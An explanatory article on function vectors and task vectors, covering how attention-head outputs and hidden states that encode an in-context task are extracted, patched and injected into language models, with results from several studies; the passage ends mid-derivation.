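# Function vectors and task vectors: how language models represent the task a prompt specifies

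## Background: how a prompt can tell a model which task to do

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. A capable model continues the text "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" with "dirty", without being instructed to give opposites. Each worked pair, such as "hot → cold", is a demonstration, and the final, unanswered item, "clean", is the query. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied this ability in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and described the prompt as "a form of task specification". The examples or a plain instruction specify the task, and the model does it by predicting what comes next. Brown, Mann and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns the task on the spot or only recognises one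 from its training.

A model needs information about the task at the point where it chooses its next word. "Clean →" on its own could call for a French translation or a past tense, and only the demonstrations rule these out. In October 2023, two groups independently found that they could extract much of this information from a model processing one prompt, as a single vector (a long list of numbers), and insert it into the model as it processed another. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) called theirs a function vector in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, and Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) called theirs a task vector in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. A further question is whether the vector for "give the opposite" has parts that also serve other tasks, or whether the model might hold a separate object for each task, perhaps even for each way of presenting it.

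Experiments on these vectors need prompts that do not specify the task, so that any success can be attributed to the vector. A zero-shot prompt contains only a query, such as "clean →", with no demonstrations. (Brown and colleagues used "zero-shot" for a prompt with an instruction but no examples, which does specify the task.) A shuffled-label prompt keeps the demonstrations but reassigns their outputs at random, as in "hot → small, big → cold, clean →", so it has the format of a task but follows no consistent rule. Todd and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still sometimes guess the task from the wrong answers.

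### Inside the model

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are units of text such as words or fragments of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A language model then turns each token into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest model that Todd and colleagues used has 28 layers, and the largest has 80.

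Each token position has a running vector, and every layer adds its output to it. This running vector is the residual stream, or hidden state, at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. Todd and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next as

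$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's multilayer perceptron (a small network that works on one position at a time), and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of its attention head $j$. Applying the equation to every layer up to $\ell$ shows that the hidden state is the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the attention heads and perceptrons at that position so far. Each head's contribution is therefore a specific vector.

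Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head assigns weights only to the current token and the tokens before it. It reads a vector from each of these positions, takes the weighted average, and adds a transformed version of the result to the current hidden state. The heads in a layer work in parallel and, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, independently, so their outputs add up. The demonstrations all come before the final "→", where the model must predict the answer. Since only heads carry information across positions, any information about the demonstrated task at that arrow came through heads, so Todd and colleagues searched only among them.

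An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text has "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", induction heads raise the probability of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads play a major part in in-context learning in general. But literal copying could not answer "clean →", because the prompt contains neither an earlier "clean" nor "dirty".

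After the last layer, an output layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that same output layer to a hidden state from a middle layer, to read it as a distribution over words. Lincroft and colleagues caution that this is an approximation. Later layers may overwrite the word that ranks highest at layer 10, and some information the model relies on may not appear as a word at all. Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations (the vectors inside a running model) as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction will stand for something a person can name.

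### Overwriting and adding

Neither reading can establish that the model uses what a vector contains, so researchers intervene on its activations. Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with one saved from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the routine. For example, researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on a similar prompt, "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation with its saved counterpart and measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for every activation of interest.

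The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. If the saved run used an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the patch would locate where the model represents the language of the text. The experiment cannot detect anything the two prompts have in common. A patch that restores the right answer in a run that would otherwise fail shows that the activation was sufficient there, but not that it was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the result holds only for the kinds of prompt tested.

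For in-context learning the natural pair is a proper prompt and a shuffled-label one. Todd and colleagues average each head's output at the last token over many prompts showing a task $t$, which gives a vector $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ for that head. Then they run the model on a shuffled-label prompt, patch in this average, and record how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises. If the probability of "dirty" goes from 0.05 to 0.15, say, the rise is 0.10. The mean rise over prompts $p$ and tasks $t$ is the head's average indirect effect:

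$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \operatorname{mean}_{t,\,p}\big[\,P(y \mid p,\; a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}) - P(y \mid p)\,\big]$$

A head with a high average indirect effect is a function-vector head.

Injection means putting a vector $v$ into the hidden state $h$ while the model runs on another prompt. One can overwrite $h$ with $v$, which is patching again, or add $v$ to $h$, usually with a strength $\alpha$, to get $h + \alpha v$. If a hidden state had only two numbers, (2, 1), and the vector were (0, 3), overwriting would give (0, 3) and lose the original values, while adding with $\alpha = 1$ would give (2, 4). *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) suggests that the difference matters most in late layers, where overwriting can erase results the model has already computed and adding cannot correct them.

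It is not obvious that adding a vector to a model's state should do anything sensible. Todd and colleagues argue that neighbouring layers write into a common space, the running sum, so it is meaningful to total the outputs of heads from several layers and add the total at one of them. But all the later layers respond non-linearly to the altered state. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, therefore argues that the architecture guarantees nothing about what an added vector will do in later layers, and that methods relying on addition have to be justified by their empirical results. That seems right, especially when the vector is itself a sum of vectors for different tasks.

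### Function vectors and task vectors

A function vector is the sum of the average outputs, on prompts showing a task, of the few heads with the largest average indirect effect. With $\mathcal{A}$ for that set of heads, the function vector for task $t$ is

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

and one injects it by adding it to the hidden state at the last token.

A task vector is the full hidden state, at a middle layer, of the last token in a prompt that demonstrates a task. Hendel and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the colours of fruit and vegetables. They end the prompt with a dummy query, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", and save the hidden state at the final arrow at a chosen layer. Then they run the model on "Corn →" alone and replace the hidden state at its arrow, at the same layer, with the saved one. The dummy query ensures that the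 saved vector doesn't already contain the answer for corn, and the second prompt has no demonstrations.

Task vectors and function vectors overlap. By the running-sum equation, a task vector from layer 14 includes what every function-vector head up to layer 14 wrote on that prompt. It also includes the initial vector of the arrow token and everything the other components wrote, including plum. A function vector leaves out the other components, and averaging over prompts removes much of what is specific to any one prompt. So if task vectors from two presentations of a task differ, part of the reason may be that a task vector contains much besides the task. Papers also use the names inconsistently. Yanaka and Yamamoto explain the difference but use "function vector" for both.

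Ilharco and colleagues' *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced an older sense of "task vector", the difference between a model's weights after further training on a task and its weights before. Some work still uses the term this way, for instance Zhou, Han and colleagues' *No Task Vector Is an Island* (2026), which is about merging separately trained models. Hendel and colleagues' task vectors are instead activations, and they leave the weights unchanged.

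### What would count as a reusable part

A primitive is a part that serves many tasks, keeps its role in each, and combines with other parts in a predictable way. Yanaka and Yamamoto take the idea from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that human thought is systematic. On their account, anyone who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" can also understand "The dog didn't chase the cat", because both sentences combine the same components. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that systematicity is a property of representations, not of behaviour, so a run of correct answers would not prove it.

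Writers on language models have adopted the vocabulary. Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *AlgoTrace*, define an algorithmic primitive as a minimal computational operation observed in a reasoning process, such as finding the nearest city in a route-planning problem. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) treats function vectors as a way to access "minimal, reusable units of computation". A vector that reliably brings about one task may not be reusable, because other tasks may not share the vector or any part of it. It could instead be a bespoke representation, meaning one that is specific to a single task or presentation and impossible to predict from the representations of other tasks.

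Three tests separate the two views. If tasks are built from primitives, the representation of a task should stay the same when its presentation changes. The mildest test changes only the demonstrations and dummy queries, across which Hendel and colleagues write that a vector representing the task "should remain stable". More demanding tests change the layout ("Q: hot A: cold") or replace the examples with an instruction ("Give the opposite of each word"). "The same" can mean that the vectors from two presentations point in nearly the same direction, or that the vector from one, injected into the other, makes the model do the task. The second can be true without the first, since later layers might respond alike to rather different vectors.

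Components should also be shared across tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) investigates this because researchers had explained in great detail how models do particular tasks, but it was unclear what those explanations implied about other tasks. However, Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task, in which case it reveals little about how the model does that one. They distinguish consistency, where the same components recur across examples of a task, from specificity, where a task's components differ from those of unrelated tasks. A primitive for "capital of" ought to appear in every task that asks for a capital and be absent from translation. The usual method for finding function vectors ranks heads by an effect averaged over all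 tasks, so it selects the same heads for every task by construction. Evidence of sharing therefore has to come from ranking the heads separately for each task or from what the heads write. As a functional check, Lippl and colleagues propose injecting a vector from one task while the model does another and seeing whether the expected operation becomes more frequent.

The most demanding requirement is that the vector for a new task be predictable from the vectors for others. Todd and colleagues set this up with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". Copying the first item gives Italy, copying the last gives France, and the capital of the first is Rome. If each task is a choice of position plus an operation on the chosen word, the vector for "capital of the last item" should be

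$$v_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

because "first" and "copy" cancel. The question is then whether this vector, made without a single demonstration of the new task, gets the model to answer "Paris", and how it compares with a function vector from prompts that do demonstrate it. Lippl and colleagues allow a weight on each term of such sums. That is reasonable, but a sum whose weights someone has tuned on the new task is a weaker prediction than one with the weights fixed beforehand. Failure is ambiguous too. Given that later layers respond non-linearly, a failed sum counts against parts that combine by addition, and parts that combine by some other regular rule would remain possible.

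On the bespoke view, all three should fail. The vector for the opposites task would be unrelated when the prompt uses arrow-format examples and when it uses an instruction, knowing the components behind one task would not help identify those behind another, and vector arithmetic would produce nothing usable.

However, the tests need not agree. The same few heads might serve every task but write contents specific to each, so the heads would be reusable but the task representations would not. A task could have one vector that works in every prompt format but has no arithmetic relation to any other task's vector, so it would be reusable as a whole but have no reusable parts. Or the arithmetic might work only for tasks that divide cleanly into choosing a word and then changing it, in which case the answer would differ by task.

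## Extracting a function vector from a few attention heads

Todd and colleagues first tried a simpler vector. They ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on many prompts that demonstrate opposites, and averaged the hidden states at the last token of one layer. Then they added this average to the hidden state at the same layer while the model processed a zero-shot prompt with a new word. When they did this at layer 12 of 28, GPT-J produced the right opposite 24.3% of the time, so the hidden state does carry information that induces the task. But the average also contains whatever else the prompts have in common, such as their layout. They arrived at the function vector by trying to find the components that supply the task information and keep only their output.

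### Averaging, patching and ranking

Each prompt has ten demonstrations followed by a query, laid out as "Q: hot" on one line and "A: cold" on the next. For a task $t$, Todd and colleagues collected a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts that the model answers correctly, and averaged what each attention head writes at the last token:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

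Here $a_{\ell j}(p)$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$. The query changes from prompt to prompt, so averaging removes most of the information a head passes on about individual queries. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every prompt about opposites, its average is close to that vector.

Every head has such an average, including heads that have nothing to do with the task. To find the ones that matter, they patched the averages into shuffled-label prompts, one head at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They averaged this rise within each task and then across tasks, so that every task counts equally, and ranked the heads by the result, called the average indirect effect.

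The GPT-J experiment used 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each. GPT-J has 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 heads, so patching them one at a time takes 448 × 25 × 18 = 201,600 runs. In each task, such as translation, the answer does not appear in the prompt, and the model given ten demonstrations scores higher than it would by always giving the most common answer.

The best head in GPT-J has an average indirect effect of about 0.053, and the best in Llama 2 70B about 0.037, so no single head in either model raises the probability of the right answer by more than about five percentage points on average. Averaging over tasks favours heads that help a little with every task. A head that raised the probability by 0.36 on one of the 18 tasks and had no effect on the other 17 would average 0.02, less than half the figure for GPT-J's best head.

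### Summing the heads and injecting the result

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-ranking heads. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads. They chose 10 because accuracy on most of the 18 tasks levelled off at around that number as they included more heads, though it kept improving on a few. For the larger models they also used roughly 2 to 3% of the heads, which gave 20 of 1,024 in Llama 2 7B and 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B.

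Todd and colleagues inject the vector $v_t$ at one layer about a third of the way through the model, layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. Some of the chosen heads are in later layers. One of GPT-J's ten is in layer 24, so its average output enters the model 15 layers early. As a check, they also tried adding each head's average output at that head's own layer. Accuracy was about the same for most tasks, lower for translation into French and higher for past tenses.

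A small example may help, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose a model has three heads, A, B and C, and hidden states of only two numbers. On two prompts about opposites, head A writes (1, 3) and (3, 1), so its average is (2, 2). On a shuffled-label prompt that ends with "clean", the model gives "dirty" a probability of 0.10. With head A's average patched in, the probability is 0.30, a rise of 0.20. The researchers do the same for the other heads and for a second task, naming capitals:

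| Head | Average output on opposites | Rise on opposites | Rise on capitals | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| C | (4, 0) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

If they keep the top two heads, A and B, the function vector for opposites is (2, 2) + (0, 1) = (2, 3). Head C writes the longest vector of the three, but it hardly affects the answer, so they leave it out. They then run the model on "clean" with no demonstrations. If the hidden state at the last token is (5, 1), they add the function vector to get (7, 4) and let the remaining layers run as usual. For capitals they use heads A and B again, with averages taken from prompts about capitals. If those are (−1, 0) and (1, 2), the vector is (0, 2).

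### Accuracy with no demonstrations

The main results cover six tasks: opposites, capitalising a word, the capital of a country, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural. An answer counts as correct if its first token is the one to which the model gives the highest probability. Todd and colleagues report these averages over the six:

| Model | Shuffled labels, no vector | Shuffled labels, with vector | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, with vector |
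|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The zero-shot columns are a better test of the vector because a zero-shot prompt contains only the query and the "Q:" and "A:" layout. A shuffled-label prompt about capitals still lists countries and cities, and GPT-J gets 39.1% right on shuffled-label prompts across the six tasks without a vector.

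Adding the plain layer average to GPT-J gave 79.5% on shuffled-label prompts but only 9.5% on zero-shot ones, so the selection of heads matters a good deal. But some of the gap between the layer average and the function vector may arise because the hidden state at layer 9 cannot include the output of heads in later layers, whereas the function vector makes that output available earlier.

Accuracy varies widely between tasks. In the experiment that reports results for each task, GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy with the function vector was 83.2% on capitals and 19.7% on past tenses. On 34 further tasks, the average was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. Those tasks included picking the fruit out of a list of animals, naming the person mentioned in a sentence, and giving the currency of a country. In GPT-J, the vectors for synonyms, for the sentiment of a film review and for an athlete's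 sport had little effect at any layer.

These percentages need some care, because the main tests counted only queries that the model answers correctly when it sees ten demonstrations. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 queries correctly that way, and the vector on its own recovers 30 of those 60. The reported accuracy would be 50%, though the model answers only about 30% of all the queries. Todd and colleagues say as much, and describe the figures as the proportion of the model's own task performance that the vector encodes. For GPT-J they also ran the test on all queries, and accuracy fell only slightly on a few tasks, so the filter does not produce the effect. It does make comparisons between models looser than they look. Llama 2 70B's 83.8% and GPT-J's 57.5% refer to different sets of queries, each being the set that the model in question could already handle. (When they tested sums of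 function vectors for different tasks, they counted every query.)

The models date from 2021 (GPT-J) to 2023 (Llama 2), and other researchers have since run versions of these experiments on newer ones.

### Other layouts and ordinary sentences

If a function vector represents a task and not a particular kind of prompt, it should work in prompts that look different from those that produced it. Todd and colleagues took GPT-J's vectors from the "Q:" and "A:" layout and added them to prompts in 20 other layouts, such as "Input: clean Output:" and "x: clean f(x):". Zero-shot accuracy rose from 6.2% to 40.0% on average, and accuracy with shuffled labels from 32.3% to 76.2%. The vectors worked better in the original layout, where these accuracies reached 57.5% and 90.8%. The standard deviation of the zero-shot figure was 16.7 points, against 1.7 in the original layout, so how well the vectors work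 depends on the layout.

They also put the query into ordinary English sentences and let GPT-J continue. Unlike in the other tests, they add the vector at the last token of the prompt and again at every token the model generates, and they accept the right answer anywhere in the first five tokens (ten for capitals). With the vector for opposites, accuracy across five sentences was between 46.0% and 67.7%, compared with at most 2.7% without it. Given 'The word "limitless", means', GPT-J continues with "without limits" when the vector is absent and "finite" when it is added. For plurals, the best of the five sentences gave 82.9%. For most tasks, accuracy was lowest with the opening "When I think of x, I usually", where the French vector gave only 19.0%. The past-tense vector reached 67.2% in one sentence, compared with only 19.7% in its original layout, perhaps because the scoring was looser.

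Some of the continuations go beyond the demonstrated task. The French vector comes from pairs of single words, but with it GPT-J translated "daily" as "tous les jours" and kept writing in French after some translations. With the capitals vector, GPT-J continued a remark about the Netherlands with Amsterdam instead of tulips and windmills.

One of the five sentences is "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". With the vector for opposites, GPT-J completes it with an opposite 52.7% of the time, such as "heal" for "injure". The vector can therefore outweigh an explicit cue in the text. Todd and colleagues suggest that the representation a model builds from demonstrations is similar to one it uses in ordinary text. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the vector is sufficient to elicit the task there. It doesn't establish that GPT-J produces anything like this vector when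 ordinary text calls for an opposite.

### Why the vector seems to trigger a computation

The same vector leads GPT-J from "limitless" to "finite" and from "improvement" to "deterioration", so it cannot contain the answers themselves. It could still work in a simple way, as a fixed offset between words. In older work on word vectors, researchers found that adding one constant vector to the vector for a word often lands near the vector for a related word. Todd and colleagues point out that opposites cannot work like this. Suppose that adding $v$ to the vector $w$ for "big" gives the vector $w'$ for "small". "Small" has "big" as its opposite, so both of these must hold:

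$$w + v = w' \quad\text{and}\quad w' + v = w$$

If adding $v$ to $w$, the vector for "big", gave the vector for "small", and adding $v$ again gave the vector for "big", then $w + 2v = w$, so $v = 0$ and the two words would have the same vector. The same reasoning applies to "the next item", where seven steps from Sunday lead back to Sunday. GPT-J on its own answers "Sunday" with "Sunday" and "December" with "December", but with the vector for this task it answers "Monday" and "January". The argument excludes only an offset that has to land exactly on the right word, which is the simplest form of the idea.

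The vector's effect also depends on the layer where it is added. Accuracy is highest when the vector is added in the early and middle layers, and it drops sharply to almost nothing about two thirds of the way through the model. In Llama 2 70B, the drop comes after layer 48 of 80. If the vector simply raised the probability of certain words, adding it near the end should work about as well as adding it in the middle, because the residual stream carries whatever enters it through to the output. The natural explanation is that components in the middle layers respond to the vector and find the opposite or the capital, so adding it after those layers is too late. The evidence is weaker for tasks where the answer is already in the prompt, such as choosing an item from a list, because GPT-J's accuracy on them varies less with the layer.

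To see which words a function vector encodes, Todd and colleagues also applied the model's output layer directly to the vector, as in the logit lens, to get a distribution $D(v_t)$ over the vocabulary. The top words often belong to the right category. The vector for capitals gives Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, and the vector for past tenses gives words like "received" and "changed". The vector for opposites gives "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal in general. But the vector for French gives mostly meaningless fragments.

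Perhaps, then, a function vector works by favouring a list of suitable words. To test this, they built a new vector for each task that encodes the same words. They kept only the top $k$ words of $D(v_t)$, called the resulting distribution $Q_{tk}$, and searched for a vector that decodes to it:

$$\hat v_{tk} = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{v}\ \mathrm{CE}\big(Q_{tk},\, D(v)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two distributions match. The match was nearly perfect, yet with the top 100 words the rebuilt vectors mostly failed. These are GPT-J's zero-shot accuracies:

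| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalising | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital of a country | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For opposites, the rebuilt vector has the same 100 leading words as the original but almost none of its effect. Capitals are the exception, presumably because a list of capital cities helps with that task. In the last column, matching the whole vocabulary restores most of the effect for French and opposites. But a vector in GPT-J has only a few thousand numbers, so one that has to reproduce 50,000 probabilities cannot differ much from the original, and some recovery is to be expected. The experiment is good evidence that the leading words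 are not what makes the vector work, but weaker evidence that the vector holds information no decoding into words would capture. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that injection often succeeds even when the logit lens cannot find the right answer at any layer.

The vector's effects on individual queries fit the idea of a trigger rather well. With "South Africa" as the query, the capitals vector raised the log-probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7, and that of "Johannes" by 4.2. London and Moscow, which are among the vector's own top words, gained only 1.3 and 1.1. So the injection mostly promotes words that suit the query, and the model must have worked those out after the vector went in. Accuracy can miss this effect. For example, the French vector failed on "wolf", but it raised the probability of "lou", a fragment of "loup", more than that of any other token.

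### How well the procedure holds up

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function vectors on many more models, in a study of up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. They used 11 tasks: opposites, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions. They compared each model's accuracy with the vector and no demonstrations to its accuracy with five demonstrations. With settings close to the original ones, the vector reached 90% of the five-demonstration accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. They then varied the number of heads from 2 to 1,024 and multiplied the vector by factors from 0.5 to 64, keeping the best result for each combination. That raised the share to 52%, but in about a quarter of the combinations the vector still did not reach even half of the five-demonstration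 accuracy.

By a rough reading of the figures above, none of GPT-J's six tasks would meet the strict 90% mark, so the retest contradicts the original results less than it may seem to. The retest's low figure also depends partly on translation out of English, which went badly in many models. The searched figure, however, is generous, because Da Silva and colleagues picked the best settings on the same 50 test words they used for scoring. It seems that function vectors exist in many models but that the recipe doesn't transfer without adjustment.

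They tried stronger vectors because a function vector can be small next to the hidden state it is added to. Size could also help explain the late-layer collapse. Todd and colleagues always added the vector at its original size, and a vector too small to matter in late layers would produce a similar drop. The drop is so sharp that size is unlikely to explain all of it, but we can't tell from those curves alone how much of it is due to size.

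The number of heads needed also varied. In Mistral 7B, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Da Silva and colleagues take this as evidence against the assumption that a few heads carry the task information. But the ranking may also be responsible. It averages over tasks, so heads that matter mainly for capitals could rank low and be included only after many others.

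*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) applies the original measure for scoring heads to 37 tasks, with 100 prompts each. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) worked with vectors from instructions and replaced the patching with a method that traces a prediction backwards through the network and credits each head with a share of it. This method was faster and selected better heads. They also got better results by spreading the injection out than by adding one summed vector, whereas a similar comparison in GPT-J had shown little difference.

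*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) selects heads without patching. It predicts what each head would output if the head gave every word in the prompt its usual amount of attention, then picks the heads whose actual output differs most from the prediction. The method needs only one run of the model per prompt, and its vectors work about as well as those from causal ranking. Since such different ways of choosing heads all yield working vectors, function vectors are probably not an artefact of one scoring rule. These results don't show how such heads arise in training.

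All these vectors average over many prompts, which hides how the demonstrations in any one prompt produce the vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, therefore defined a function vector for a single prompt, as the sum of what the chosen heads write at its last token. Working mainly with Gemma 2 2B, they then blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only one demonstration and the query, which gave a separate vector $v_i$ for each demonstration. A weighted sum of these comes close to the vector for the whole prompt:

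$$v_{\mathrm{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights $w_i$ depend on a demonstration's position and are the same for every prompt in a batch. The average cosine similarity between the sum and the real vector was at least 0.925, where 1 would mean the same direction, and injecting the sum recovered most of the real vector's effect. When some pairs in a prompt fit two different tasks, such as copying a word and changing its letters, the heads attend more to the pairs that fit only one. A function vector therefore does have parts that add up, but each part is one demonstration's version of the same task, not an operation that a different task could share.

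## Replacing the examples with one hidden state, and the tasks where this fails

Todd and colleagues had to find the right attention heads before they could build a vector. Hendel and colleagues skipped that step and kept the whole hidden state at the last arrow of a single prompt. They also made a bolder claim. On their account, the early layers compress the demonstrations into one vector, $\theta$, and the remaining layers apply the rule that $\theta$ encodes to the query, without going back to the demonstrations. If $S$ stands for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T$ for the model, then

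$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\,\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

The equation could easily be false. $\mathcal{A}$ has no access to the query and $f$ has none to the demonstrations, whereas every layer of a real model has access to both. A model might find the demonstration most similar to the query and adapt that demonstration's answer. The useful information would then depend on the query, and no single vector could replace the examples.

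### Separating the rule from the query

The dummy query keeps the real query out of $\theta$, and the second prompt, "Corn →" alone, keeps the demonstrations away from the later layers. Whatever those layers know about the task therefore comes from the vector. (Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking the model's attention to the query instead of using a dummy, but that worked poorly.)

Hendel et al. tested 18 tasks with one-token answers, covering letters and lists, translation, grammar and facts. The seven models were LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, GPT-J, and three sizes of Pythia from 2.8 to 12 billion. The researchers chose the layer for each model on separate data, and accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all seven. With the vector in place of demonstrations, the models kept on average 80 to 90% of their accuracy. With neither, they scored 10 to 20%.

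The averages hide a wide spread, which a few of the individual results illustrate:

| Model and task | Neither | Vector only | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-J, next letter | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| LLaMA 30B, last item of a list | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| GPT-J, upper to lower case | 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to French | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
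| LLaMA 30B, first item of a list | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

GPT-J did better on the "next letter" task with the vector than with the demonstrations. LLaMA 30B could give the first item of a list almost as well without either, so that task is a weak test of the vector. The vector worked poorly for translation out of English in the smallest Pythia model, and function vectors later did poorly on the same kind of task in many models.

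If $\theta$ represents the task, it should not depend much on which demonstrations and dummy query produced it. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks, and vectors for similar tasks, such as two translation tasks, also tended to be close together. The vectors therefore pass the mildest test for a reusable representation. However, all 50 prompts had the same arrow layout, so the experiment did not test whether the vectors depend on the layout.

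They also read the vectors with the logit lens. In LLaMA 13B, the top words seemed to describe the task. They included "alphabet" and "preceding" for "previous letter", and "English" and "translate" for French to English, none of which appeared in the prompts. In Pythia 12B, the top words for French to English were "in", "and", "m" and "d", although the vector still worked well, with an accuracy of 0.68 against 0.80 with demonstrations.

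### Setting the vector against the examples

These results show that the later layers can work without the demonstrations, but they might still use the demonstrations when present. To test this, Hendel and colleagues picked pairs of tasks with the same inputs but different outputs, such as "give the next letter" and "give the capital letter". They put demonstrations of one task in the prompt and overwrote the hidden state at the arrow with the other task's vector.

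| Task in the demonstrations | Task of the injected vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no injection | Accuracy on the injected task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past | Present to "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

By the middle layers, the arrow's hidden state already contains information about the demonstrated task, and overwriting the state erases it. The later layers could collect this information again from the demonstrations, which are still in the prompt, but the model mostly follows the vector instead. This supports the compression idea well, at least for the two pairs that do not involve lists. The list pair is a weaker test because LLaMA 7B gives the first item 87% of the time without any demonstrations or vector. Hendel and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations may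 have slightly reduced the two lower scores. But injection usually reduces accuracy somewhat anyway, and they do not report how often the model went back to the demonstrated task, so it is hard to say how much of the loss is due to the demonstrations.

"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" covers only simple tasks with one-token answers, and it acknowledges that harder tasks may need more than one vector.

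### A task vector as one blended example

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) proposed the Linear Combination Conjecture, that an injected task vector works like a single demonstration blended from the ones in the original prompt. In the ICLR 2026 version, they renamed it the "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" conjecture. They now describe the vector as encoding one demonstration distilled from the originals, and the new name doesn't specify a linear blend.

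Their argument starts from a much simpler kind of model, the linear transformer. Its attention leaves out the step that normally turns scores into weights adding up to one, which makes the mathematics tractable. The model learns to do regression from examples. Each prompt has its own hidden matrix $W$, the demonstrations are pairs of vectors with $y_i = W x_i$, and the model has to predict $Wx$ for a new $x$. Theorists had already worked out that the best single layer predicts

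$$\hat y \;\propto\; \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x) \;=\; \Big(\sum_i y_i x_i^\top\Big)\,x$$

So each demonstration contributes its output, weighted by how well its input matches the query. The sum in brackets is the model's estimate of $W$.

Dong and colleagues added a blank token between each input and output, to play the part of the arrow. They showed that such a model can learn to gather a weighted sum of all the inputs and outputs at an arrow, with weights $\beta_i$. If we inject that sum into a prompt without demonstrations, the model handles it as if it were one example, and its estimate of $W$ becomes

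$$W' \;\propto\; \Big(\sum_i \beta_i y_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i\Big)^{\top}$$

This matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank one and sends every input to a multiple of the same vector.

A task that swaps two things shows what gets lost. Let one demonstration be $(1,0) \to (0,1)$ and another $(0,1) \to (1,0)$. With both in the prompt, the estimate is

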